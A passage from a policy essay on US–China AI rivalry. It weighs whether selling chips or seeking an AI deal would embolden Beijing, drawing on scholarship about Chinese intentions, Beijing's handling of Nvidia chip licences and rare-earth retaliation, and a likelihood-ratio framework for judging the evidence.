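The report's main recommendations do not include selling China advanced chips. Washington has since followed some of its advice by setting up the AI dialogue and the channel for reporting incidents. The warning about data centres conflicts with the sabotage standoff in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which depends on each country being able to attack the other's AI projects. If deterrence protected the data centres, a country close to a decisive advantage would have less reason to fear sabotage.

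Mazarr and colleagues address the appeasement charge, quoting Gallagher's warning that seeking dialogue with Beijing instead of containing it "feeds Xi Jinping's appetite for conquest and invites war". They respond largely by arguing that détente did not rescue the Soviet Union. Soviet planners often failed to use Western technology, and the hope of outside help weakened support for the reforms the country needed. Contact with the West also showed Soviet citizens that other people lived better. Meanwhile, the United States kept its commitments to its allies and confronted Moscow in crises. Even Reagan combined pressure with offers of a better relationship. Mazarr and colleagues describe stability and firmness as "two sides of the same strategic approach".

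This is a good answer to the claim that talking to a hostile government must strengthen it, but a weaker defence of selling technology. Détente did little for the Soviet economy because it used imports badly, whereas Chinese companies have built competitive AI models with a small fraction of America's compute. Mazarr and colleagues also say that China is very unlikely to collapse as the Soviet Union did, so Washington cannot rely on time in the same way.

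RAND has withdrawn the report "for further review". Its notice gives no other explanation, so the withdrawal is not evidence for or against the report's argument.

Some restrainers also want firmness as a way to reach a deal. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of Katzke and Futerman's argument, says that Trump should bring China to the table by taking a strong stand against any attempt to build superintelligence, including in the United States. Salib would threaten to throttle China's AI development for the same purpose. Such pressure fits the spiral model only if Beijing believes that accepting the deal would end the pressure.

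How leaders describe a deal also matters. During the US–China trade war, Quek worked on another experiment, on ways of presenting a retreat as a win. According to a summary on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, the Chinese government can face less public disapproval for calming a dispute if it claims victory. But the United States can undo that benefit by claiming victory too, even if it is the one backing down. A president who wants Beijing to hold back should therefore avoid announcing that Beijing has lost.

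### Telling a frightened state from a greedy one

The objectors' main reply is that an expansionist state will accept any reassurance and keep preparing. They argue that if Washington cannot tell whether China is expansionist, it should not risk its safety by assuming that China is not.

Charles Glaser, a political scientist who generally favours cooperation, separates what a state wants from how safe it feels in *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010). A greedy state, his term for one with expansionist aims, can also be afraid. Firmness may then make it more afraid, while concessions give it more opportunities to expand. If China is both ambitious and frightened, the choice is harder than either model suggests, because each describes only part of the problem and no general rule about firmness will be safe.

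Glaser has applied his reasoning to China in a way that most objectors would reject. In *A U.S.-China Grand Bargain?* (2015), he proposed that Washington end its commitment to defend Taiwan if China settled its maritime disputes peacefully and accepted a lasting American military role in East Asia. The bargain would be reciprocal, but the United States would give up something that Taiwan could never recover, which is a much larger concession than a pacing deal would require.

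Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) explains that to show it deserves trust, a state has to make a gesture that would require an untrustworthy state to give up too much. Mikhail Gorbachev did this when he agreed in 1987 to destroy far more intermediate-range missiles than the United States did, and announced in 1988 that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million troops. A leader planning to attack Western Europe would have been unlikely to do either.

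Small gestures are much weaker evidence of peaceful intentions. Suppose China has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, and that it and the United States divide the stakes into an early step, with share s, and a later one. The United States holds back in the early step, and will hold back in the later one only if China has behaved well. By holding back early, China gives up the s it would have gained by cheating. It can then exploit the United States in the later step, for a payoff of 4 instead of 1, which gains it 3(1 − s). China therefore gains by pretending to be peaceful whenever s is less than three-quarters. Buying soybeans or joining an AI dialogue involves a far smaller share of the stakes, so an expansionist China would do both.

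A state that wants only security might also be too frightened to take such a large first step. Kydd's approach therefore works best when the step would hurt an aggressor much more than it would hurt such a state, as cutting an army built for invasion would.

The same test applies to American gestures. Washington may have sold the H200 for money or to keep China dependent, so Beijing could learn little from the sale about whether the United States was peaceful. Beijing would learn more if the United States gave up AI designed to find Chinese submarines and China could confirm it. Chip sales are therefore a poor form of reassurance even if the spiral model is right about China.

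### Restraint that nobody can check

The objectors also reply that restraint nobody can verify binds only the honest side. Aschenbrenner, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, thinks an arms control deal near superintelligence would be extremely unstable because "breakout" would be too easy. The essay also quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence is the wrong comparison because a country can build nuclear weapons and never use them, while people who fear superintelligence think building it is the same act as using it. On that view, a country that found out too late could not retaliate.

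Katzke and Futerman answer that a superintelligence project would be easier to see than most military uses of AI. It would need enormous data centres, and no economy would depend on it yet, so inspectors would not have to look inside every business that uses AI. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed far less compute. They do not address the difficulty that companies now also build enormous data centres to serve ordinary customers.

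Inspectors do not have to be perfect, however. In the trust dilemma, suppose Washington thinks China is equally likely to be a security seeker that will keep its word or a state that will cheat. Without inspections, the United States should race, because restraint requires a two-thirds chance that China will keep its word. Suppose inspectors have a chance d of catching a cheat early enough for the United States to resume racing on equal terms, which is worth 2.

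- If the United States holds back, it can expect 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2d = 2 + d.
- If it races, it can expect 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5.

Holding back is better if inspectors would catch more than half of all cheating in time. If Washington thought there was only a 30 percent chance that China was a security seeker, inspectors would have to catch about 79 percent of it. So an objector who is fairly pessimistic about China could support a pacing deal with good inspections, and a restrainer who is fairly optimistic should still reject a deal without inspections.

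These figures assume that the United States could catch up after it discovered the cheating. If a hidden project needed only a few months to reach a decisive advantage, inspectors might not find it in time.

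## What China wants, and how it has acted since 2025

A pacing deal could rely on weaker inspections if China were likely to comply, which depends partly on what China wants. The objectors' expansionism premise is that China wants more than its own security. Scholars have tested this mainly by reading what Chinese leaders tell the Communist Party and the public. Since 2025, Washington has tightened some controls and loosened others, and Beijing's response each time provides a second kind of evidence.

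### What Chinese leaders say they want

Doshi's *The Long Game* (2021) makes the most detailed case that China wants to displace the United States as the leading power. Doshi built a database of Party documents, including the memoirs, biographies and daily records of senior officials, and gave most weight to the most authoritative texts. A Party "line" outranks a guideline, which outranks a policy. He concludes that China has followed three strategies since the Cold War:

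- From 1989 it quietly blunted American power in Asia, for example by joining regional institutions to stop Washington from using them to set rules.
- From 2008 it built power of its own in the region, through a stronger navy, the loans and construction projects of the Belt and Road Initiative, and new institutions.
- Since about 2017 it has been trying to do both worldwide.

In Doshi's account, each strategy began when Chinese leaders changed their view of the United States. They came to see it as more threatening after the Tiananmen protests, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse, then as weaker after the 2008 financial crisis, and again after Brexit, Trump's first election and the pandemic.

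Much of the evidence for the global strategy comes from one phrase, "great changes unseen in a century". A *Featured Excerpt from The Long Game* (2021) traces it to conversations about Western decline after the financial crisis. The phrase was rare until January 2017, when China's top diplomat used it a week before Trump's inauguration. Xi used it in a speech to China's ambassadors later that year. He has since told officials that these changes and China's "great rejuvenation", which the Party wants to complete by 2049, are the starting point for its planning. Doshi takes rejuvenation to include surpassing the United States. His evidence for this comes less from Xi, who is often indirect about American decline, than from scholars and state media, such as a Xinhua editorial that predicted China would "re-ascend to the top of the world" by 2050.

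*What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that China is a status quo power that worries most about keeping its regime stable and whose foreign aims are limited and long-standing. The paper uses computer-assisted text analysis of 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches. Its main sources are the *People's Daily*, the Party magazine *Qiushi* and speeches by senior officials, and it concentrates on three expressions: "struggle", "the East is rising and the West is declining", and "no intention to replace the United States".

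*What China Doesn't Want* (2025), a shorter article for *Foreign Affairs*, gives some of the figures. Xi mentioned the United States in 176 speeches between 2012 and 2024, most often alongside words such as "cooperation" and "development". The article found no stated wish to be a hegemon that sets the world's rules alone in 290 speeches by Xi and two of his foreign ministers. It also reports that the phrase about the rising East appeared in only 32 *People's Daily* articles, and that when Xi uses it he often adds that China does not intend to replace the United States.

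Kang and colleagues also cite China's record on its borders. In the 1960s it gave North Korea the peak of Mount Baekdu and more than 500 square kilometres nearby. It signed border treaties with Vietnam in 1999 and 2000 and has not tried to reopen them. The Qing empire covered 13 million square kilometres at its height, against 9.42 million for China today, and Beijing does not claim most of the difference. The claim to Taiwan is much older than Xi or the Communist Party. *China’s ambitions are narrower than Washington thinks*, their restatement of the case in Pearls and Irritations, says that Taiwan is not the first in a list of targets.

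### How well the two readings hold up

*International Security* published Kang and colleagues' article and printed four letters in reply. In one, Gruffydd-Jones (2026) objects that their data show only what China says it wants. Kang and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that Beijing teaches the same message in primary schools, so its leaders must at least want their own people to believe it. Gruffydd-Jones replies that the leaders may not believe it themselves.

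Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall argue in Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues' *Correspondence* (2026) that Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms, so a search for speeches that name the country will turn up too many friendly ones. This weakens the finding about the 176 speeches in particular. *Correspondence* also includes the argument that China takes more risks as it grows stronger, even if its goals have not changed, and that Kang and colleagues overlook its clashes with its neighbours. According to Pearls and Irritations' *We want to know what China wants*, Doshi accuses them in his own letter of choosing evidence selectively and of treating an absence of evidence for ambition as evidence that there is none.

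*What Does China Want?*, an article in the newsletter Pekingnology, defends the three scholars. It argues that analysts ignore half the evidence when they dismiss every peaceful statement as propaganda and accept every hostile one as sincere. It adds that a government that has taught a message to 1.4 billion people would suffer politically for contradicting it later. The best answer, from a reader's comment below the article, is that countries that became hegemons seldom announced it beforehand. Japan, for example, described its empire as a "co-prosperity sphere" that would free Asia from the West. Chinese speeches would probably sound much the same whether or not China wanted to dominate Asia.

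Doshi's method has a related weakness, because officials may use grand language about history to flatter their leader or motivate the Party. And a scholar who predicts that China will have the largest economy by 2050 is not describing a plan to displace anyone. China Leadership Monitor's *Chinese Views of U.S. Decline* found no public source that quotes Xi unambiguously using the phrase about the rising East, so the phrase is poor evidence for either side. But Doshi's sources include documents written for officials, who need to know what the leadership wants them to do. The Scholar's Stage's *China's Vision of Victory?* argues that the Party presents modest aims to foreigners while telling internal audiences that it wants primacy.

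Mattis (2021) reviews Doshi's book largely favourably in *A Thorough Explanation of China's Long-Term Strategy*, but thinks Doshi sometimes understates China's ambitions. Doshi treats Xi's "community of common destiny" as mainly a plan for Asia, but Mattis points out that official documents apply it to the whole world. Mattis also criticises the book for neglecting fights within the Party, though he thinks these have been more about who holds power than about what to do with it.

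The evidence favors Doshi's view that China wants to be the strongest power in Asia and to weaken American influence elsewhere. It also favors Kang and colleagues' view that China doesn't plan to conquer countries it has never claimed. These views are compatible, because a state can want to be the strongest power in its region without wanting more territory.

Taiwan is the hardest case for the claim that China is a status quo power. Kang and colleagues count it among the places that the rest of the world has agreed, at least diplomatically, are Chinese. That overstates the position of the United States, which acknowledges Beijing's claim without endorsing it. Taiwan has governed itself since 1949, and taking it by force would be conquest, however old China's claim is. If China would invade once it could do so without losing much, the expansionism premise is true in the case that matters most,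 even if China would want nothing more afterwards. A rival with one limited aim is unlike Hitler, because a large enough concession might satisfy it, but here the concession would be Taiwan, which the United States has no right to give away.

An objector who fears Chinese parity in AI also needs to say what kind of Chinese expansion it would make possible. In the *Pearls and Irritations* article on the letters, Minran Liu distinguishes a China that wants to dominate East Asia from one that wants to dominate the world or invade Australia, and argues that each would call for a different response. Liu also complains that people asked about China's intentions tend to answer with facts about its weapons and political system. Scobell and He (2026) similarly complain that Americans debating China are obsessed with what it can do and pay too little attention to what it intends to do.

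Doshi's account of the three strategies partly supports both models. China adopted the first out of fear, as the spiral model would predict, and the later two when the United States looked weak, as the deterrence model would predict. But it took a financial crisis and an upheaval in Western politics to produce those later changes. A chip licence is much weaker evidence about American power, so even if Doshi is right, one sale is unlikely to change Chinese strategy.

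### What China plans to do with AI

Doshi lists AI among the technologies in which China wants to take the "commanding heights". That could mean either racing to build superintelligence or using AI more widely and productively than anyone else.

Government plans mostly concern the wide use of AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its AI Plus policy, which covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The policy calls for AI devices, agents and similar applications to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, but sets no target for superintelligence. When Xi led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, he stressed practical applications and China's need to master advanced chips and basic software itself.

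The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, follows the same approach. Perry World House's *The Defensive Aggressor* describes its priorities as technological innovation, economic resilience and steady development, and presents them as reflecting a long-standing concern with protecting China in an uncertain world. The recommendations for the plan that the Party adopted in October 2025 used more urgent language, calling for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in semiconductors and several other technologies that foreign governments could withhold.

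Some evidence suggests that China is pursuing artificial general intelligence. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI. Chinese AI executives have been clearer. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's goal was artificial general intelligence, and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said artificial general intelligence was only a starting point and superintelligence was the final goal. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years.

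An objector can say that a state as powerful as China's doesn't need to put superintelligence in a plan if its companies are already trying to build it, because it can take over their work whenever it likes. A restrainer can answer that Chinese executives' statements about superintelligence also help sell cloud services, and that American executives say the same things. The restrainer has the stronger case about the government's present priorities, but the objector is right that those priorities could change much faster than a factory or a power grid can.

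China's military purchasing also fits the pattern of wide use. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined 2,857 AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024, and found that the winners included private companies and universities as well as the traditional state-owned arms makers. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen military procurement notices that year had mentioned DeepSeek's models. An objector would conclude that a chip sold to a commercial laboratory can help the military even if it never leaves the laboratory, because the military can use the model trained on it. A restrainer would point out that the Pentagon also buys from commercial AI companies, and that a state arming only for its defence would do the same.

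If Beijing cares more about using AI than about reaching superintelligence first, it would give up fairly little by accepting a limit on the largest training runs. That makes a pacing deal more likely. It also makes China's signature weak evidence of its intentions, because a state that wanted to dominate Asia with factories, drones and ordinary AI could sign such a deal and still pursue that goal.

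### The chips Beijing turned away

After the United States agreed to sell chips, China did not simply take them and ask for better ones, as the emboldening premise suggests it would.

In July 2025, the month Washington said H20 sales could resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the chip. State media warned that foreign chips could be used for surveillance or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that the H20 had any such feature, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter ending that October.

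After Trump approved the H200, Chinese commentators argued openly about whether to buy it. Wang and Delach, in *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a review of that debate for CSET, found that those in favour saw computing power as the greatest barrier to Chinese AI. The *People's Daily* had carried an interview admitting that the chip China was allowed to buy could not meet the training needs of the largest models. The opponents had four main arguments:

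- Washington could cut off the supply again, as it had in April 2025 when it stopped H20 exports without warning.
- Imports would take orders from Chinese chipmakers just when they needed customers and experience.
- The chips might contain hidden ways to monitor or disable them.
- Engineers who wrote their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, would find it expensive to switch to Huawei's equivalent later.

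The last argument starts from the same point that American supporters made in favor of the sales, which was that they would keep China dependent. Officials in Beijing understood this aim, and it gave them a reason to refuse.

The Chinese government chose to ration H200 chips. According to Wang and Delach, it authorised 400,000 for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and considered making companies buy a quota of Chinese chips with every order. The US State Department also caused delays by pressing for tighter conditions in February 2026.

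Later reports seem to conflict. On 19 September 2026, Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) reported that Chinese customs was still blocking the H200s. Washington had cleared about ten companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but no chips had shipped by the May summit. In July, a US trade official said that very few had reached China or Hong Kong. Yet Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter ending 25 October.

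The Reuters report that AsiaOne published on 18 November explains most of the difference. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months, while about 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. If an H200 sells for about $27,000, $2.4 billion buys about 89,000 of them, roughly what a handful of companies with 10,000 each and some smaller buyers would have taken. The chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion, so Nvidia cannot have counted most of them in that quarter's sales. The September report was therefore right that customs was holding up nearly all the licensed chips, but it missed a small number that were getting through or soon would.

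After Nvidia stopped shipping the chips in November, its new chair, Harvey Jones, said "national security dynamics" were causing major changes in its market (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). Nvidia had little reason to send more chips because so many were already waiting in Hong Kong.

The Chinese government kept out the chips in Hong Kong, which were equal to about two-thirds of everything Huawei was expected to make in 2026. This is awkward for objectors who fear China gaining computing power. If the government believed that superintelligence was two or three years away and would decide the rivalry, it would probably have let the chips in. Objectors can reply that Beijing is preparing for a longer contest, in which a chip industry that nobody can cut off matters more than a year of faster training. They can also point out that Chinese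 companies could rent Nvidia's chips abroad, so China lost less by refusing imports. Both replies are plausible, but if the first is right, China is further from a decisive advantage than objectors usually assume.

A restrainer would attribute the same conduct to fear. Washington had withdrawn the H20 without warning, and in December 2025 the official newspaper *Economic Daily* argued that a temporary loosening could not repair the loss of trust. Fear fits the timing well. But a state planning a war over Taiwan would also want to end its dependence on American chips first, so the refusal is weak evidence about which kind of state China is.

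Beijing did ask Washington to ease its controls on high-bandwidth memory. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials wanted this as part of a trade deal. Memory is the part Huawei lacks most, so granting the request would have helped China make its own chips, whereas buying H200s might have held its chipmakers back. The request came a few weeks after the H20 decision and concerned the same kind of control, as the research on yielding would predict. A restrainer can fairly answer that China had wanted the memory since Washington restricted it in December 2024, and that a government loses nothing by asking during a negotiation.

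### Chips that were never licensed

Smugglers were bringing banned chips into China while Beijing was keeping licensed ones out. The Washington think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that spring.

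The largest suspected case concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore company. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's chips, and that American officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around the controls. Nvidia said at the time that it had found no evidence that chips had been diverted. Even if the chips stayed in data centres in Southeast Asia, Chinese companies may have rented them, which was legal for most of that time.

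An objector would say that smuggling on this scale shows how much Chinese developers need American chips, whatever officials say about self-reliance, and that if Washington cannot enforce a ban, it could not enforce conditions on licensed sales either. A restrainer would say that buyers everywhere try to get around embargoes, and that a company breaking American law to train a chatbot is not evidence of its government's plans for Asia. The restrainer has the better reading of China's aims, but the objector is right about enforcement. Weak enforcement also counts against a pacing deal, because inspectors who lose track of chips would struggle to tell how much computing power China had.

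Knowing whether the Chinese authorities helped the trade would be more revealing. They have not stopped it, but they have no duty to enforce American export rules, so their tolerance is weak evidence that they direct it.

### Rare earths as a reply

China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and chipmaking machines. Its restrictions on these and other minerals have usually followed an American restriction within days.

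| What Washington did | What Beijing did next |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2024: tightened controls on chips, memory and chipmaking equipment | 3 December: banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| 2 April 2025: announced high tariffs on nearly every country | 4 April: required export licences for seven rare earths |
| 29 September 2025: extended its export blacklist to firms that listed companies own | 9 October: added five more rare earths, and claimed control over foreign goods containing Chinese ones |
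| 30 October 2025: suspended the September rule at Busan | Suspended the October controls |

In China's recent conduct, the best evidence for the restrainers is that Beijing imposed each new control in response to an American one and suspended its broadest controls when Washington suspended its own rule. The October measures also copied the American method of regulating goods made in other countries, and called for special scrutiny of exports for advanced chips and for AI with military uses. The spiral model predicts this kind of exchange, in which each government thinks the other started it.

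But the objectors can reasonably point to the size of Beijing's replies as well as their order. Washington's September rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies was serious for Chinese firms, while Beijing's October controls could have stopped factories all over the world. Those controls also took time to prepare, so Beijing must have been planning to use its grip on minerals before the September rule gave it an occasion. Washington suspended its rule in response to the threat, and by Lutnick's account it had already brought the H20 into the bargaining over minerals.

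China's actions after the truce are also less favourable to the restrainers. It kept control over the licences for the first seven metals. In *CEIAS Considers*, a collection of short assessments of the September summit, Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues (2026) report growing discontent in Washington that China has not fully carried out its promises. Bessent said China had to make more progress even as he announced that the truce would last until 10 January 2027. A frightened state might hold back supplies because they are its only protection against new chip controls, but a state that had learned that pressure works would hold them back too.

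China has responded firmly to pressure, but it has not clearly raised its demands after each American concession. For example, it did not announce broader mineral controls after the H200 decision in December 2025. The evidence from minerals that concessions embolden China is still thin. It would become much stronger if Beijing threatened another cut-off in January to obtain something new.

### Beijing's answer to a slowdown

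China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September 2026 essay on slowing AI down "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan's article on the reply. The article's headline summarizes the reply as calling the plan a Cold War script. The ministry treated one executive's essay as evidence of American policy, although Amodei was asking the White House for things it had not agreed to.

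The *Global Times*, a Party newspaper, published reactions from three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who follows the telecoms industry, pointed out that Amodei admitted a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation, but also wanted to restrict China's chips, computing power and models and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with China's open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as a technology that will settle national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

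An objector would read the reply as evidence that Beijing regards American worries about safety as a trick and would not slow down itself. A restrainer would point out that Xiang attacked the combination of a slowdown with containment, and did not argue that AI is safe or that no country should slow down. The reply fits well with Salib's prediction that China would refuse any deal that left it permanently second. The restrainer's reading is closer to what the researchers said, but it is incomplete, because neither they nor the ministry proposed terms that China would accept, even though this was an easy occasion for Beijing to suggest a fairer slowdown if it wanted one.

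In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for a world organisation for AI cooperation, which China offered to host in Shanghai. A restrainer can see this as a willingness to accept common rules. On Doshi's account, China gains influence over the rules by building institutions. The proposal included no limit on Chinese AI, so it is better evidence of who Beijing would like to run the talks than of what it would give up in them.

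### What Beijing offered and refused at the summits

When Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the two sides discussed common safety standards for AI but signed nothing. The US trade representative said afterwards that they had not discussed chip controls. Xi announced that the two countries had agreed on "strategic stability" as the framework for the next three years, and said that China would not give Iran military equipment.

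On the morning Trump arrived, a research institute of China's Ministry of State Security published a report on relations with the United States. *Lost in Translation* (Garcia 2026) compares the Chinese and English versions. The report describes the present as a "strategic stalemate", Mao Zedong's name for the second of three phases in a long war. Neither side can win in that phase, and the weaker one uses the pause to build its strength before attacking in the third. The report doesn't mention a third phase, but it calls unification with Taiwan inevitable. The English version describes struggle as a tool for cooperation, while the Chinese version uses the phrase "seeking cooperation through struggle", which a Party official would recognise as Mao's method of getting better terms from an opponent.

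This is stronger evidence than most speeches, because the institute advises the Party's top foreign policy body. An objector can use it to argue that Beijing sees stability as a time to prepare. Garcia, who does not go that far, thinks that China's wish for stability is probably genuine, that the new channels are useful, and that Washington's only mistake would be to take them as a sign that the competition is ending. Chinese diplomats did not repeat the phrase "strategic stalemate" in the weeks after the summit.

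The report gives less support to the premise that concessions embolden China. It credits China's improved position to its economic strength and its success in resisting American pressure, so the institute was confident because China had withstood the tariffs and controls. A restrainer can conclude that American firmness produced the confidence that objectors expect from concessions. An objector can answer that China withstood the pressure partly because Washington eased it when Beijing restricted mineral exports.

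In September the two governments agreed to the AI dialogue and the channel for reporting incidents. Björn Jerdén, who directs the Swedish National China Centre, compared the results with what he thought Xi had come for:

| What Xi wanted | What he got |
|---|---|
| No return to the trade war | A two-month extension of the truce, and plans to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods each way |
| Looser controls on technology | None |
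| Recognition as an equal | A lavish state visit and warm praise from Trump |
| Less American support for Taiwan | No new concession that either side has confirmed |

Beijing accepted the AI dialogue without getting chips in return. If it had wanted to use American fears about AI to regain access to technology, this was the time to insist, and there is no public sign that it did. A restrainer could take that as evidence of a real interest in safety, but it is weak evidence because the dialogue commits China to nothing measurable. November's understanding in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in military decisions also commits China to nothing measurable, and both armies can accept it without changing any of their weapons.

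The most worrying sequence of events concerns Taiwan. After the May summit, Trump said he was holding back an arms package worth about $14 billion and called it a negotiating chip. In September, Xi urged Washington to say that it opposes Taiwanese independence, which goes further than its usual position of not supporting independence. Beijing had asked the Biden administration for the same change of wording, so the request does not prove an objector's claim that Trump's willingness to bargain over Taiwan emboldened Xi to ask for more. But Jerdén thinks Xi may regard the delay of the arms package as proof of Chinese leverage. If so, the concession most likely to embolden Beijing in 2026 was that delay, which was unrelated to AI.

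## What evidence would tell the two readings apart

Officials in Washington can judge what Xi concluded from the delayed arms package only by what he does next, and a frightened government often acts just as an ambitious one would. The objectors think China is expansionist, while the restrainers think it seeks security. Either kind of state can fear the United States, so signs of fear do little to show which kind China is. Its conduct is more informative when China has just become safer or could gain something at little risk.

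### Evidence that fits both readings

A state needs ships and missiles whether it plans to take Taiwan or expects an American naval blockade. A military build-up is therefore weak evidence of ambition unless the new forces are much better suited to attack than to defence.

A refusal to sign an agreement on AI is nearly as ambiguous, because a security seeker with China's history might refuse a fair deal. *MAD problem*, an article from May 2026, cites Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, who says that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. China's "unequal treaties" with foreign powers in the 19th century have made its officials wary of deals that might lock it into second place.

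An expansionist state might sign an AI agreement. NIPP, an American research institute sceptical of arms control for AI, argues that China knows it is behind and would gain by slowing everyone else down while it tried to speed up. It compares this with Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles. If NIPP is right, a Chinese signature could be slight evidence of expansionism. Refusing an agreement need not show ambition either, since Americans also refuse them for other reasons. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology.

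China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips also fits both readings, since either kind of state would want a supply that nobody could cut off. Bauerle Danzman describes a legitimate debate about whether American controls slow China's progress or speed up its drive for self-sufficiency by giving Chinese chipmakers a captive market. If the controls speed up that drive, Washington has helped cause the behaviour it finds suspicious.

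### How far one observation should move an opinion

The usual measure of evidence is the likelihood ratio. Here it is the chance of seeing something if China is expansionist, divided by the chance of seeing it if China is a security seeker. A ratio of 1 means that the observation is worthless as evidence. Otherwise, the ratio changes the odds that China is expansionist:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

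Suppose an official thinks the two readings are equally likely (odds of 1 to 1), then sees China do something that is twice as likely if it is expansionist as if it is not. The odds become 2 to 1, so the chance that China is expansionist rises from 50 to 67 percent. A colleague who started at 20 percent (odds of 1 to 4) would move to 33 percent (1 to 2). Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, but they still disagree.

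The absence of a threat is also evidence. If an expansionist China would make a certain threat 60 percent of the time and a security-seeking China 30 percent of the time, the chance of seeing no threat is 40 percent in the first case and 70 percent in the second. Seeing no threat would therefore lower the first official's estimate that China is expansionist from 50 to 36 percent.

### Ten observations

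The percentages below are rough judgements of how likely it is that each kind of China would act in a given way if the occasion arose. The last column gives the situation as of early December 2026.

| What China does | If it is a security seeker | If it is expansionist | What this favours, and by what ratio | Seen so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns away licensed American chips | 70%, since Washington could cut them off | 70%, to prepare for a conflict | Neither | Yes |
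| Joins an AI dialogue or a hotline | 90%, to avoid accidents | 90%, since it gives nothing up | Neither | Yes |
| Asks for more of the same after an unforced concession | 70%, since asking is free | 85%, since it also expects to succeed | Expansionism, 1.2 | Arguably, on memory chips in August 2025 |
| Makes a demand on a new subject after an unforced concession | 25%, since it has no new fear | 50%, to test for further weakness | Expansionism, 2 | Not clearly |
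| Threatens to cut off minerals when Washington has imposed nothing new | 15%, since it would be risking a calm it wants | 45%, since the threat has worked before | Expansionism, 3 | No |
| Increases pressure on Taiwan as chip controls ease | 30%, for unrelated reasons | 60%, since it sees less resolve | Expansionism, 2 | Disputed |
| Slows its own AI companies after a serious accident | 60%, to stay in control | 50%, for the same reason | Security seeking, 1.2 | No |
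| Matches an American restraint at real cost to itself | 40%, if it can check on the Americans | 10%, since it would rather gain ground | Security seeking, 4 | No, and Washington has offered none |
| Accepts foreign inspectors in data centres and chip factories | 30%, if the Americans accept them too | 6%, if it thinks it can still cheat | Security seeking, 5 | No, and nobody has publicly offered this |
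| Cuts the forces it would need to invade Taiwan | 10%, since it also wants to deter independence | 1%, since it would lose its main option | Security seeking, 10 | No |

By these figures, the events of the past year should hardly have changed anyone's mind. Consider an official who starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that China is expansionist. The request for looser controls on memory and the absence of an unprovoked minerals threat since the Busan truce, taken together, lower that to 44 percent. If the official also treats Xi's September request about Taiwan's independence as increased pressure, the chance rises to 61 percent. But there is a good case for leaving that request out, because Beijing had asked the Biden administration for the same thing.

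The ratio for Taiwan is the hardest to judge. Research on states that back down suggests that yielding mostly invites challenges over the same kind of issue, so even an expansionist China might not treat a chip licence as a sign that it could put pressure on Taiwan. But China does link Taiwan to other issues. *MAD problem* notes that China ended climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited the island. Both readings predict that China would respond this way to an American act it disliked, so the episode doesn't help tell them apart.

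A better test was due in January, when the truce expires, but Washington has made the result harder to interpret. Besides the November rule on rented computing power, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its export blacklist on 23 November, according to Rhodium Group. If China now restricted minerals again, it could be responding to these measures. The terms it set would be better evidence than the threat itself. If Beijing asked only for the repeal of the November measures, either kind of state might do that. If it asked for something it had not had in October, such as Blackwell chips or a new American statement on Taiwan, that would favour the objectors' reading.

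None of the three observations that would most favour the restrainers has been made, but two of them could occur only after an American offer. In September Bessent rejected a pause in AI development, saying, "We can’t pause. You can’t, because the Chinese won’t pause", as quoted by the Center for American Progress. He may be right, but the United States has not tested this by making an offer. The third observation, a cut in China's invasion forces, could occur without an offer, but even a China that sought only security would be unlikely to make one, so its absence is almost no evidence against the restrainers.

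### How sure Washington has to be

An official does not need to know what China wants, only whether the chance that it is expansionist is low enough for a particular step. Call that chance q. Let L be the harm from accommodating an expansionist China, compared with confronting it, and S the harm from confronting a security seeker, compared with accommodating it. Accommodation has the lower expected cost when

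qL < (1 − q)S

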